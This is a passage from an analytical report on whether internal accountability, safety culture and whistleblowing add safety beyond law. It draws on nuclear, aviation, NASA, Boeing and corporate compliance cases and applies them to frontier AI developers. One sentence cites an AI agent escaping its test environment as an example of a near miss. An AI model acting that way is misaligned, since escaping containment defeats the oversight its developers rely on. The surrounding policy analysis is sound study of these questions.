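Release software can check whether a test exists, but not whether it was any good. Braithwaite thought that in the drug industry many small acts of irresponsibility, or technical breaches, too often did more harm in total than flagrant crimes, and that rules could not cover them all. A company's culture, he wrote, "more than anything else determines the safety of its products". He described an Australian company that was trying to make good judgement a habit. Executives wrote down each ethical dilemma and passed it up until it reached someone who knew of a precedent. New kinds of dilemma could go as far as the chief executive, and the written decision was passed back down for others to follow.

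Where the law leaves caution to a company's judgement, though, its rivals are free to be less cautious. Drug executives told Braithwaite that marketing managers might press quality control to pass an almost-acceptable batch, especially when big customers were threatening to switch suppliers. Giving in can make financial sense. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $40 million and cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The delay would reduce the expected damage by $100 million. But if the developer would have to pay only $5 billion of the damage, the delay would save it only $5 million on average, so launching on time would be more profitable. A good committee could still choose the delay, but it would be asking the owners to give up an expected $35 million.

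The best reply is that the law can make caution less costly, which is the main idea of responsive regulation. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that a regulator should start by cooperating, get tougher with a company that abuses its trust, and ease off when the company improves. *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes the steps of their "enforcement pyramid", which run from persuasion through warning letters and civil penalties to criminal penalties or the loss of a licence. Ayres and Braithwaite expect that the tougher the sanctions at the top, the less often regulators will need them. A careful company gains from this approach because officials spend their time on its careless rivals.

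In this theory, internal accountability depends on law. The theory holds that delegation to companies should be "neither wholesale nor unconditional", and that citizens' groups should take part because a regulator that cooperates closely with an industry may end up serving it. Legal backing also helps managers who want to be careful. Braithwaite cites the economist Thomas Schelling's point that workers are more likely to wear safety helmets when management can say the government insists.

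By this standard, the American AI laws form a rather short pyramid because they give officials no licence to revoke, while the European rules form a taller one. If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, the same internal committee should have more influence over a release in Europe than in California.

### The reporting chain

Much of this disagreement is about which step fails between a hazard and its remedy. Someone has to notice the hazard, that person has to speak, and the company has to act. If $n$ is the chance that someone notices, $r$ the chance that they then report it, and $a$ the chance that the company then fixes it, the share of hazards the chain catches is

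$$c = n \times r \times a.$$

The numbers below are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured these chances inside a frontier developer.

| Situation | Someone notices | They report it | The company acts | Hazards caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12% |
| Staff speak up more | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 19.2% |
| Staff speak up more, managers act less | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.8% |
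| Law forces action | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 27% |
| Law forces action, staff speak up more | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 43.2% |
| Law forces action, company stops looking | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9% |

Because the chances multiply, the value of speaking up depends on how often the company acts on reports. Raising the reporting rate from 0.5 to 0.8 catches an extra 7.2 hazards in every hundred if the company acts on 40% of reports, but only 1.8 if it acts on 10%, and 16.2 if the law makes it act on 90%. A company could therefore run an excellent speak-up campaign and still become less safe if its managers were meanwhile learning to ignore reports. In practice, the reporting rate would probably fall too.

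The last row puts numbers on Coglianese and Lazer's worry. A duty to act makes each report more valuable, but if it also leads the company to look less hard, the chain can catch fewer hazards than it would without the duty. They conclude that a government that forces companies to act on what they find must also be able to see how they searched, and they list whistleblower protection among the ways to achieve this.

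An average can also hide poor results in the cases that matter most. Suppose half of all hazards are cheap to fix, and the company acts on 70% of the reports about them. Fixing the other half would delay a launch, and the company acts on only 10% of those reports. It still acts on 40% of reports overall, and the chain still catches 12% of hazards. But the chain catches 21% of the hazards that are cheap to fix and only 3% of those that would delay a launch, which is roughly the pattern Braithwaite expected from voluntary programmes.

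If an outside check, such as a regulator or an independent evaluator, leads to a fix for 20% of hazards by itself and works independently of the internal chain, the two together miss $0.88 \times 0.80 = 70.4\%$ of hazards and catch 29.6%. The internal chain then adds 9.6 points rather than the 12 it would add alone, because the outside check would have caught some of the same hazards. If the outside check caught half of all hazards, the internal chain would add only 6 points. Better outside detection therefore partly replaces internal detection, whereas a law that forces companies to act makes internal detection more valuable.

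The 9.6 points shrink if both checks tend to miss the same hazards. If half of all hazards are invisible to everyone, the internal chain must catch 24% of the visible half and the outside check 40% to keep the same overall rates. Together they catch 54.4% of the visible hazards, or 27.2% of the total, so the chain now adds 7.2 points. If insiders catch only what the outside check would have caught, the chain adds nothing. This could happen if outside evaluators rely on the company's own tests and documents. If insiders and outsiders catch entirely different hazards, the chain adds its full 12 points. So the claim that insiders see hazards first matters most for hazards that outsiders would never have seen.

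### What each side predicts

If internal accountability adds safety, we should find fewer serious accidents in older hazardous industries at sites where staff report freely and managers respond, even among sites under the same regulator. At frontier developers, we should find launches that were delayed or changed because of an internal objection, even though this hurt the business and no law required it. We should also find that staff expect a response when they raise a concern, that those who object usually keep their jobs and some influence, and that companies discover many of their own worst problems before outsiders do.

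Sceptics expect policies and committees to multiply after scandals, or when the law rewards them, but to change few decisions. If they are right, internal checks would catch problems that are cheap to fix and fail on expensive ones, especially when a rival is about to release a model. Companies would loosen their written commitments shortly before those commitments began to constrain them. Staff would know about hazards and keep quiet, or speak up and then leave, and journalists, outside researchers or accidents would reveal the most serious failures.

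A company could have a well-written safety framework whether or not internal accountability makes it safer. The same is true of a hotline that receives few calls, because staff may have little to report or may expect nothing to come of reporting. The two sides disagree most clearly about what a company does when an employee asks it to give up something expensive and the law allows it to ignore the request.

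## Studies of safety culture in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries

Decades of accidents, near misses and staff surveys at nuclear plants, airlines and space agencies offer the best available test of whether speaking up prevents accidents. The surveys suggest that it does, though modestly. The accident investigations are more vivid but harder to learn from, partly because successful launches don't get similar investigations.

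### From Chernobyl to a questionnaire

The IAEA's advisory group coined the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster, which laid most of the blame on the plant's operators. In 1992 the group shifted most of the blame to the reactor's design, but it cited poor safety culture in both reports. Culture may have been a deep cause that the group correctly identified in 1986, or the concept may be loose enough to fit almost any accident.

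In its 1991 report on safety culture, the IAEA group accepted that attitudes are intangible but expected them to have observable effects. An auditor at a nuclear plant can count outstanding repair orders, check how long safety equipment stays out of service, and see whether bonuses depend only on output. Other effects require an observer on site, who can watch whether staff stop and think when something unexpected happens, and whether managers defend a delayed restart to impatient colleagues. The group also described legislation as the highest level affecting plant safety, so it did not intend culture to replace law.

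Most researchers use questionnaires, which measure what psychologists call "safety climate". Griffin and Curcuruto quote an influential 1980 definition by Dov Zohar, which amounts to workers' overall picture of safety in their organisation. Culture also includes assumptions so familiar that staff no longer notice them, and a questionnaire will probably miss those.

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) examined 29 safety climate questionnaires, with 3 to 69 questions each. Some included questions about how dangerous the job was, which reveal little about the employer, since firefighting is risky under even the best fire chief.

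### Surveys and accident rates

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled 90 studies from industries that included mining, hospitals and offshore oil, and found that a better safety climate was associated with fewer accidents and injuries. The correlation was −0.14 for individuals' own perceptions and −0.39 for the shared perceptions of groups, where 0 would mean no association and −1 a perfect one. The group-level correlation was stronger in studies that used medical or official records than in the two that relied on workers' own accounts, so it doesn't seem to come from cheerful workers forgetting their accidents.

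Most of these studies measured climate only once, and many counted accidents from before the survey. If a colleague loses a finger in March, staff will probably rate safety lower in April. Beus and colleagues therefore separated studies that measured climate before the injuries from those that measured it afterwards.

| Meta-analysis | When researchers measured climate | Sample | Correlation with accidents or injuries |
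|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Mostly at the same time or afterwards | 27,639 individuals | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | Mostly at the same time or afterwards | 421 groups | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | After the injuries | 16,011 individuals | −0.16 |
| Beus and colleagues | After the injuries | 251 groups | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Before the injuries | 448 groups | −0.24 |

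The last row matters most here. As a rough guide, a correlation of −0.24 means that about 58% of the groups in the worse half for climate would later fall in the worse half for injuries, compared with 42% of the groups in the better half. That difference is useful across an industry but is a poor guide to what will happen at one site. The association weakened when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, and it varied so much between studies that it could be zero or reversed in some workplaces.

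On these figures, injuries predict opinions slightly better than opinions predict injuries. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke (2006), which combined data on individuals and groups, found the opposite, with −0.33 when climate was measured before injuries and −0.22 when it was measured afterwards. Which predicts the other better is therefore unsettled, but in both analyses climate predicted later injuries to some extent.

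Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, studied the demands jobs place on people and the resources they provide. Across 203 samples with 186,440 people, a supportive environment was the resource that most consistently explained burnout, engagement and safety outcomes in every industry. This fits the climate studies, though burned-out staff may also rate their surroundings as less supportive.

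These studies mostly count injuries to staff, such as falls and cuts. That is a bigger problem for anyone interested in AI, because a company that is good at preventing such injuries can still be bad at preventing disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

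Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, came closer to measuring disaster risk. In 2010 they surveyed 2,876 people at 63 nuclear sites, 97% of those in the United States, and compared each site's average score with its operating record. Sites with better scores had fewer unplanned emergency reactor shutdowns in the same year (a correlation of −0.37) and in the next (−0.27). The researchers compared the overall score with 11 performance measures in each of the two years. Of the 22 correlations, 21 were in the expected direction and 13 were statistically significant. The staff injury rate was not significantly related to the score in either year, which fits the lesson of Texas City.

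All 63 sites had the same regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so differences in the law can't explain the result. This is probably the best statistical evidence that culture adds something to legal compliance, but it falls well short of proof. A plant that already runs smoothly may get both better survey scores and fewer shutdowns, and simple correlations don't adjust for that. An emergency shutdown is also a warning sign rather than an accident. The researchers worked for the NRC and the industry's safety body, both of which had promoted safety culture for years.

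Better evidence would come from changing the culture and measuring what happened. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of attempts to prevent accidents, published up to 2015. Engineering controls, such as machine guards, reduced injuries more than other approaches, particularly when workers didn't have to decide whether to use them. Efforts to improve safety climate, such as training leaders to communicate about safety, had modest effects over short follow-ups. Regulation and enforcement also had fairly small effects, but they reach so many workplaces that the total benefit could be large. For a frontier developer, this favours software that blocks the release of untested models over workshops on speaking up.

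### Why better hospital units recorded more errors

In a study published in 1996, Edmondson, who later developed the idea of psychological safety, compared eight nursing units in two teaching hospitals. Medical researchers counted drug errors by reviewing patients' charts and asking staff. Units that nurses rated highly for leadership and working relationships had more recorded errors, the opposite of what Edmondson expected. The highest error rate among the units was about ten times the lowest.

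Edmondson suspected that staff in the better units were more willing to talk about errors. She sent an assistant, who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results, to observe the units and interview the nurses. He ranked the units by openness, and his ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded errors. The study covered only eight units and had no independent count of the true errors, so some of the open units may have made more mistakes, but a difference in reporting is the more likely explanation.

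The number of reported problems is the true number multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose a hospital unit makes 100 errors a year and staff report 20% of them, which gives 20 reports. A new manager then cuts errors to 60 and persuades staff to report 60% of them, which gives 36. Reports have risen by 80% even though errors have fallen by 40%. A hospital that disciplined units for high counts would punish the new manager, and staff would soon report less.

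Underreporting also distorts injury statistics. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that workers fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. A workplace with a bad safety climate can therefore record fewer injuries than occur, which would make the link between climate and injuries look weaker than it is.

Unlike internal reports, reports to outside bodies may become less common as safety culture improves. In the nuclear survey, sites with better scores had fewer safety allegations to the NRC in the following year (−0.36). Staff who trust their managers have less reason to take concerns to a regulator. A healthy company might therefore have many internal reports and few external ones, while a company whose staff are afraid to speak up might have few of either.

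### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended that NASA postpone the next day's launch of *Challenger* because the forecast was unusually cold. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. The worst leakage they had seen came on the coldest previous launch, at 53°F, and they advised against flying below that temperature. NASA managers challenged their reasoning. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

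Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had warned his superiors in a memo six months before the launch that the joints could cause a catastrophe and loss of life. The objection on the eve of the launch never reached the most senior NASA officials responsible for approving it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, though she had expected to find that they broke rules to keep to a schedule. Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in 1981, and the design did not allow for such damage. Engineers studied it, concluded that there was enough margin and cleared the next flight. They repeated the process when worse damage appeared, and used each successful flight as evidence for the next decision. Vaughan named this "the normalization of deviance". On her account, a rule requiring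 managers to follow the review process would not have stopped the launch, because they did follow it.

NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry, again killing seven people. The design specification allowed no debris from the tank, yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which investigators had pictures. Engineers asked for images of the wing while *Columbia* was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The accident investigation board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". It also found that NASA's safety staff depended for funding on the programmes they were supposed to check, even though the first disaster, 17 years earlier, had prompted a reform of the safety organisation.

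The law set hardly any minimum standard in either case, because NASA is a government agency and no outside regulator had to approve a shuttle launch. Internal accountability was the main protection, and it failed on the expensive decisions, much as the sceptics would predict.

Both accounts rely on hindsight. To judge how much weight an engineer's objection deserves, we would need to know how often engineers objected just as strongly before flights that went well, and accident reports rarely include that information. The reports do show where managers placed the burden of proof. In 1986, engineers felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when they were used to having to prove it was safe. In 2003, engineers needed evidence of damage to justify requesting the pictures that would have shown it.

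### A hole in a reactor at Davis-Besse

FirstEnergy, which operated the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, had a regulator, detailed rules and a duty to report honestly. In early 2002, workers at the plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed for the purpose, was holding back the high-pressure cooling water.

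Staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had recorded warning signs. Reports and photographs from an inspection in 2000 show rust-coloured deposits of boric acid on the reactor lid. The company restarted the plant without fully cleaning the lid or looking underneath. *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, lists Davis-Besse among the plants that had severe safety problems because managers ignored workers or retaliated against them.

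FirstEnergy did not meet its legal duties. When the NRC asked plants of this type in 2001 about cracks that could cause such leaks, the company gave false and incomplete information about past inspections. The NRC later fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, and the company paid another $28 million under an agreement with federal prosecutors. Better internal accountability would have helped here mainly by making the company obey the law, so it would not count as added value in the strict sense.

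Legal oversight failed too. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general found that the wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs played a large part in that decision. Regulators also have cultures, and according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC*, only 61% of the agency's staff felt in one survey that people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal.

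After the discovery, the NRC used its legal power to demand a change of culture. By late 2003 FirstEnergy had replaced the lid and made the other repairs, but the agency kept the reactor shut because the company had not made enough progress on its safety culture. The NRC allowed a restart in March 2004. So a regulator can make culture a condition of operating, at least after a scare. The NRC hasn't made this a general rule. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, points out that in its 2011 policy statement the agency tells plant owners a good safety culture is important but doesn't require them to have one.

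### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing's case is the closest of these to a frontier developer's, because the fault was in software and the regulator relied heavily on the company's own staff. A system on the 737 MAX called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It took readings from a single external sensor, and false readings triggered it before both fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows some Boeing employees to check compliance on its behalf. These employees also owe a duty to the regulator, so their role is a form of internal accountability with legal force. In a 2016 company survey, which a whistleblower later gave to Congress, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey worked as intended, giving Boeing evidence of the problem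 about two years before the first 737 MAX crash.

A Boeing engineer had also raised the specific hazard in 2015, asking in an email whether the aircraft was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing went ahead with a design that relied on one sensor.

The FAA certified the aircraft, and both the agency and Boeing later maintained that the design had complied with the rules. A congressional committee concluded from this that the rules were inadequate. But in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Stronger internal checks could have improved safety by leading Boeing to question a design that the rules permitted and to make sure the FAA knew what it was approving.

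Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture, and the panel reported in February 2024, almost five years after the second 737 MAX crash. It found a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff on safety. Boeing had by then set up new safety procedures and several reporting channels, but many employees found them confusing and preferred to report concerns to their own managers. Boeing had also tried to protect staff who work on the FAA's behalf from interference by reorganising their unit, but the panel thought the new structure still left room for retaliation. An outsider who read only Boeing's policies would not have seen these problems.

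### Confidential reports and peer review

Aviation also has one of the best-regarded reporting systems in any industry. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington because its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach anyone else. The FAA then set up a system for reporting such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over receiving the reports.

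Staff at the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) remove names and other identifying details from reports, look for hazards and issue alerts. The FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern crimes or accidents. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. This gives pilots a selfish reason to report, and they and other aviation staff have filed well over a million reports. But reporting is voluntary, so nobody can use the total to estimate how often a hazard occurs. It is also hard to measure how many accidents the system has prevented, because cockpits, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

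American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect and grade each site. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, attributes INPO's success mainly to operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could finish the whole industry. INPO kept its grades from the public but revealed them to the assembled chief executives of the operators, who could see which of their peers were falling short.

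Rees also shows how much this peer pressure depended on the law, comparing the NRC to a gorilla in the closet that INPO could threaten to let out. INPO's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to change much. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room, and shut the plant down. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top leadership soon left.

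Reactor operators also had financial incentives for safety. Under federal law, they all share the cost of compensation if damages from an accident at one plant exceed that plant's own insurance. Their mutual insurer took INPO's grades into account. The chemical industry's voluntary code began without similar financial incentives.

Emergency shutdowns fell steeply in the decade after INPO's founding. The NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, so INPO was not solely responsible for the decline. INPO also had failures, such as Davis-Besse, which was a member throughout the years when acid was eating through its reactor lid.

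### How much carries over to AI labs

The link between safety culture and safety performance would be much harder to measure in frontier AI. Morrow and colleagues surveyed 63 nuclear sites. They describe an earlier study of only 13 offshore oil installations, where the correlations were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. With ten frontier developers, a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.63 to reach the usual threshold for significance, and the strongest for the overall score in the nuclear survey was −0.45. Even if culture mattered as much in AI as it does at nuclear plants, a survey comparing developers would probably fail to detect the effect. Researchers could instead compare teams within a company, if companies allowed it.

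Nuclear researchers could also study emergency shutdowns in place of disasters, because every plant records them in the same way. AI developers have near misses, such as an agent escaping its test environment, but they have no common definition of a near miss and no body like ASRS to collect reports. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation by their employers, but it doesn't offer leniency to a developer that reports its own mistakes.

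INPO would be especially difficult to copy. Its inspectors could recognise a well-run plant because reactors change slowly and engineers broadly agree on how to operate them. AI specialists still disagree about what makes a good test for dangerous capabilities, and a test can go out of date within a year. This is an obstacle for anyone who wants nuclear-style standards, including some former OpenAI employees. Most American utilities in the 1980s also had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other their methods. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. They may share a reputation, since a disaster at one lab could bring harsh regulation for all, but they don't share liability as reactor operators do.

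Vaughan's account of gradual acceptance probably applies better to AI labs, and may understate the problem there. NASA had written specifications, so investigators could later see that the O-rings and the foam had departed from them. A developer's safety framework plays a similar role, but the developer can rewrite it when a new model comes too close to a threshold. Each revision may be reasonable, but outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from the drift Vaughan found, and insiders might not be able to either.

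The burden of proof doesn't depend on the technology. For the engineer with the three-week-old test result, only the four-day test could show whether the newer model is dangerous. Without it, she can't prove that the model is dangerous, and the launch manager can't prove that it is safe. The launch will wait only if the release committee puts the burden of proof on him.

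## Studies of internal reporting lines, compliance programmes and self-regulation

An engineer's concern has to reach the release committee before the committee can put the burden of proof on the launch manager. Ordinary companies have run hotlines, ethics offices and voluntary codes for decades, and researchers have compared their records with later lawsuits, fines and pollution. Most of this research is about fraud, harassment and toxic waste rather than disasters. But it covers many companies, and some studies compare companies under more and less legal pressure, which accident investigations can't do.

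### Hotline reports and later lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports made through the hotlines of more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which supplies telephone and web reporting systems to over half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. The researchers could see what kind of problem each report concerned, how much information it gave, how extensively managers reviewed it and the outcome of the review, but not names or the report's text.

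The two researchers gave figures from an earlier version of the study, covering over 900 companies, in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Companies whose staff used the hotline one standard deviation more actively (roughly the gap between a middling company and one on the edge of the top sixth) had on average 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, notes that the published version also links a higher volume of reports to fewer and smaller government fines.

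Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits. As in Edmondson's hospital study, a high count may reflect willingness to report rather than more problems. If companies differed mainly in how many problems they had, those with more reports should also have had more lawsuits, so willingness to report probably explains more of the difference. Many executives would have expected companies with more reports to have more lawsuits. According to a NAVEX Global article on the study (2018), many leadership teams had a stated goal of zero reports, which a company can easily reach by not telling staff that the hotline exists.

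Whether the reports prevented the lawsuits is much less clear. Companies with active hotlines were also older and more profitable, and companies with weak corporate governance used theirs less. Good management may explain both the higher number of reports and the lower number of lawsuits, and statistical controls account only for differences that researchers can measure. Companies whose accounts showed more signs of manipulation also received fewer hotline reports. Stubben and Welch point out that hotlines may prevent manipulation, or that managers who manipulate accounts may prefer not to promote a hotline. Employees who get a fair hearing inside the company may also be less likely to sue it, in which case the hotline saves the company money without making anyone safer.

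Every company in the study had a hotline, so the results don't show whether having one helps. This is partly a strength, because listed companies must have a way to receive complaints about accounting anyway, and the study compares what they do with it beyond that minimum. But lawsuits and fines mostly follow alleged breaches of the law, so if active hotlines reduce lawsuits and fines, they do so largely by helping companies obey the law.

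### From the supervisor to the regulator

Hotline data contain little about what employees do after their company ignores them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has some evidence on this from the reward programme it runs under the Dodd-Frank Act. In *Going Dark(er)*, Platt (2023) recalls that when the programme began, many people worried it would undermine corporate compliance programmes, because employees might skip the internal channel and go straight to the SEC for a reward.

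About 60% of recipients of SEC whistleblower awards in the 2021 financial year were current or former insiders, according to the SEC's *OWB 2021 Annual Report* (2021). More than three-quarters of these insiders had first raised the matter internally, or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew about it. In 2019, seven of the eight recipients had taken their concerns to the company (SEC, 2019).

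The SEC rarely hears about the cases that companies resolve, so this figure doesn't show how often internal channels fail. Suppose 1,000 employees report fraud internally and their companies deal properly with 950 of the reports. The other 50 employees go to the SEC, along with 15 who never tried the internal channel. Then 77% of the insiders who reach the SEC reported internally first, although internal reporting worked 95% of the time. The share would also be 77% if only 50 employees had reported internally, every company had ignored them, and they had gone to the SEC along with the same 15.

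Even this limited information has become scarcer. Platt found that the SEC dropped the figure from its 2022 report without explanation, and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) also omits it. The SEC still encourages internal reporting and can pay a larger award to someone who tried it.

In one case, an employee kept reporting misconduct internally until the employer investigated and sent its findings to the SEC, which opened its own investigation. The SEC awarded the employee more than $37 million in July 2024 (SEC, 2024).

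Other companies have discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. Guggenheim Securities' compliance manual barred staff from contacting any regulator without approval from its legal or compliance department. HomeStreet, a financial company in Seattle, tried to find out who had tipped off the SEC. It suggested it could refuse to cover the legal costs of the person it suspected, according to the SEC (2017).

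American law also gives employees a reason to report outside their company early. In *Digital Realty* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who has told only her manager must rely on other laws, such as Sarbanes-Oxley.

Beri and Baker (2026) studied the whole whistleblowing process in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases, spanning 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and typically spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each one.

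| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report went to someone inside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went to someone outside it | At least 83% |
| Whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| Whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Whistleblower was unjustly dismissed | 20–30% |
| Reporting harmed the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
| Reporting helped the whistleblower's career | 17–30% |

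The ranges reflect missing information. For example, Beri and Baker confirmed retaliation in 17 cases and could not rule it out in three others. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. Most of the wrongdoing was ongoing, and where its end date was known, it had typically lasted about three years.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, contains only people whose reports succeeded, and favours famous cases. People whose managers fixed the problem on the first day, or who gave up, would be unlikely to appear in it, so the selection of cases partly explains the shift towards outsiders. The focus on famous cases may also inflate the retaliation rate, since a dismissal makes a better news story. Even if the 30 cases were a random sample of all whistleblowers, the retaliation figure would have a margin of error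 of about 18 percentage points. The shift towards outsiders is probably real, though, because Beri and Baker cite other research that found it without the same bias towards famous cases.

Before reporting, at least 43% of the whistleblowers feared retaliation and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act. A company that promises only to protect people who report would address just the first worry.

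### Rewards, anonymity and protection

In an experiment, researchers can offer a reward or protection to randomly chosen participants and see whether they report more often. But participants usually play for small sums or say what they would do in an imaginary case.

Rewards have the clearest support. In a laboratory game described in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020), financial rewards made employees significantly more likely to report lawbreaking that benefited their firm and harmed the public, without much weakening their wish for social approval. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which also found that rewards increase reporting but found conflicting evidence on whether money crowds out moral motives. In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) surveyed more than 2,000 employees and found that rewards could be counterproductive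 for people who already felt a duty to report. This may matter in practice, because at least 87% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers seemed to have some moral motive.

The case for anonymous reporting is weaker than its popularity suggests. Kaplan and Schultz (2007) asked business students how likely they would be to report various questionable acts. Adding an anonymous channel made them less likely to use the ordinary ones, so some anonymous reports would have replaced named ones. Hunton and Rose (2011) found that audit committee members considered anonymous allegations less credible and would put fewer resources into investigating them. For example, if anonymity raised the chance that staff report a hazard they notice from 50% to 60%, but lowered the chance that the company acts on the report from 40% to 30%, the company would act on 18% of the hazards staff notice, down from 20%.

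*Whistleblower protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested the effects of protection in a game with employers, employees and prosecutors. Protection encouraged reporting, but it also gave employees who expected to lose their jobs a reason to make false claims, so prosecutors had less reason to trust the reports they received.

These experiments are mostly about illegal acts. Public reward programmes also usually fund their rewards from penalties, and a hazard that the law allows leads to no penalty. A frontier developer that wanted to reward its engineers for finding such hazards would have to pay them itself.

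### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had most of the usual parts of a compliance programme, including a code of ethics, ethics training, a hotline, an internal investigations unit, and board committees for audit and risk. It also set sales targets that many branch employees could meet only by cheating. Staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised or did not need. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations into its sales practices between 2002 and 2016.

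According to a 2017 report by the bank's independent directors, an internal investigator wrote in 2004 that cases of sales cheating had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. The investigator suggested reducing or dropping the targets, but the bank kept them. Instead, it dismissed about 5,300 employees in the five years before the scandal broke in 2016. A board committee heard in 2015 that about 230 had been dismissed, and the directors said they learned the full number only when the bank settled with regulators in September 2016.

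Some employees who reported the cheating suffered for it. Wells Fargo dismissed a manager in 2010, after the manager reported suspected fraud to superiors and to the ethics hotline. In 2017 the US Department of Labor ordered the bank to rehire the manager and pay about $5.4 million in back pay, damages and legal fees.

People noticed the problem and reported it internally, and the bank acted. But it treated each case as the fault of an individual employee, which was far cheaper than giving up the targets. A newspaper investigation in 2013 and a lawsuit by the city of Los Angeles in 2015 put more effective pressure on the bank. It dropped the targets soon after agreeing to pay $185 million in the 2016 settlement.

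The bank's main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, was also slow to act. It later found that its examiners had known in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the incentive scheme but had not followed them up properly. Internal reporting and outside regulation were therefore not enough while the bank and its regulator tolerated the cause of the problem.

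McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002), in *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality*, tested whether ethics programmes at large companies were associated with fewer violations of workplace safety law, and found no support for this. The result fits the theory of symbolic compliance, but companies with bad records may also have built larger programmes in response.

### Voluntary codes and laws that require planning

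In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans lost confidence in the whole chemical industry, and the share who viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The code listed over 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to verify it. The association expelled no members for falling short in the code's first decade.

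King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other companies. It used the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

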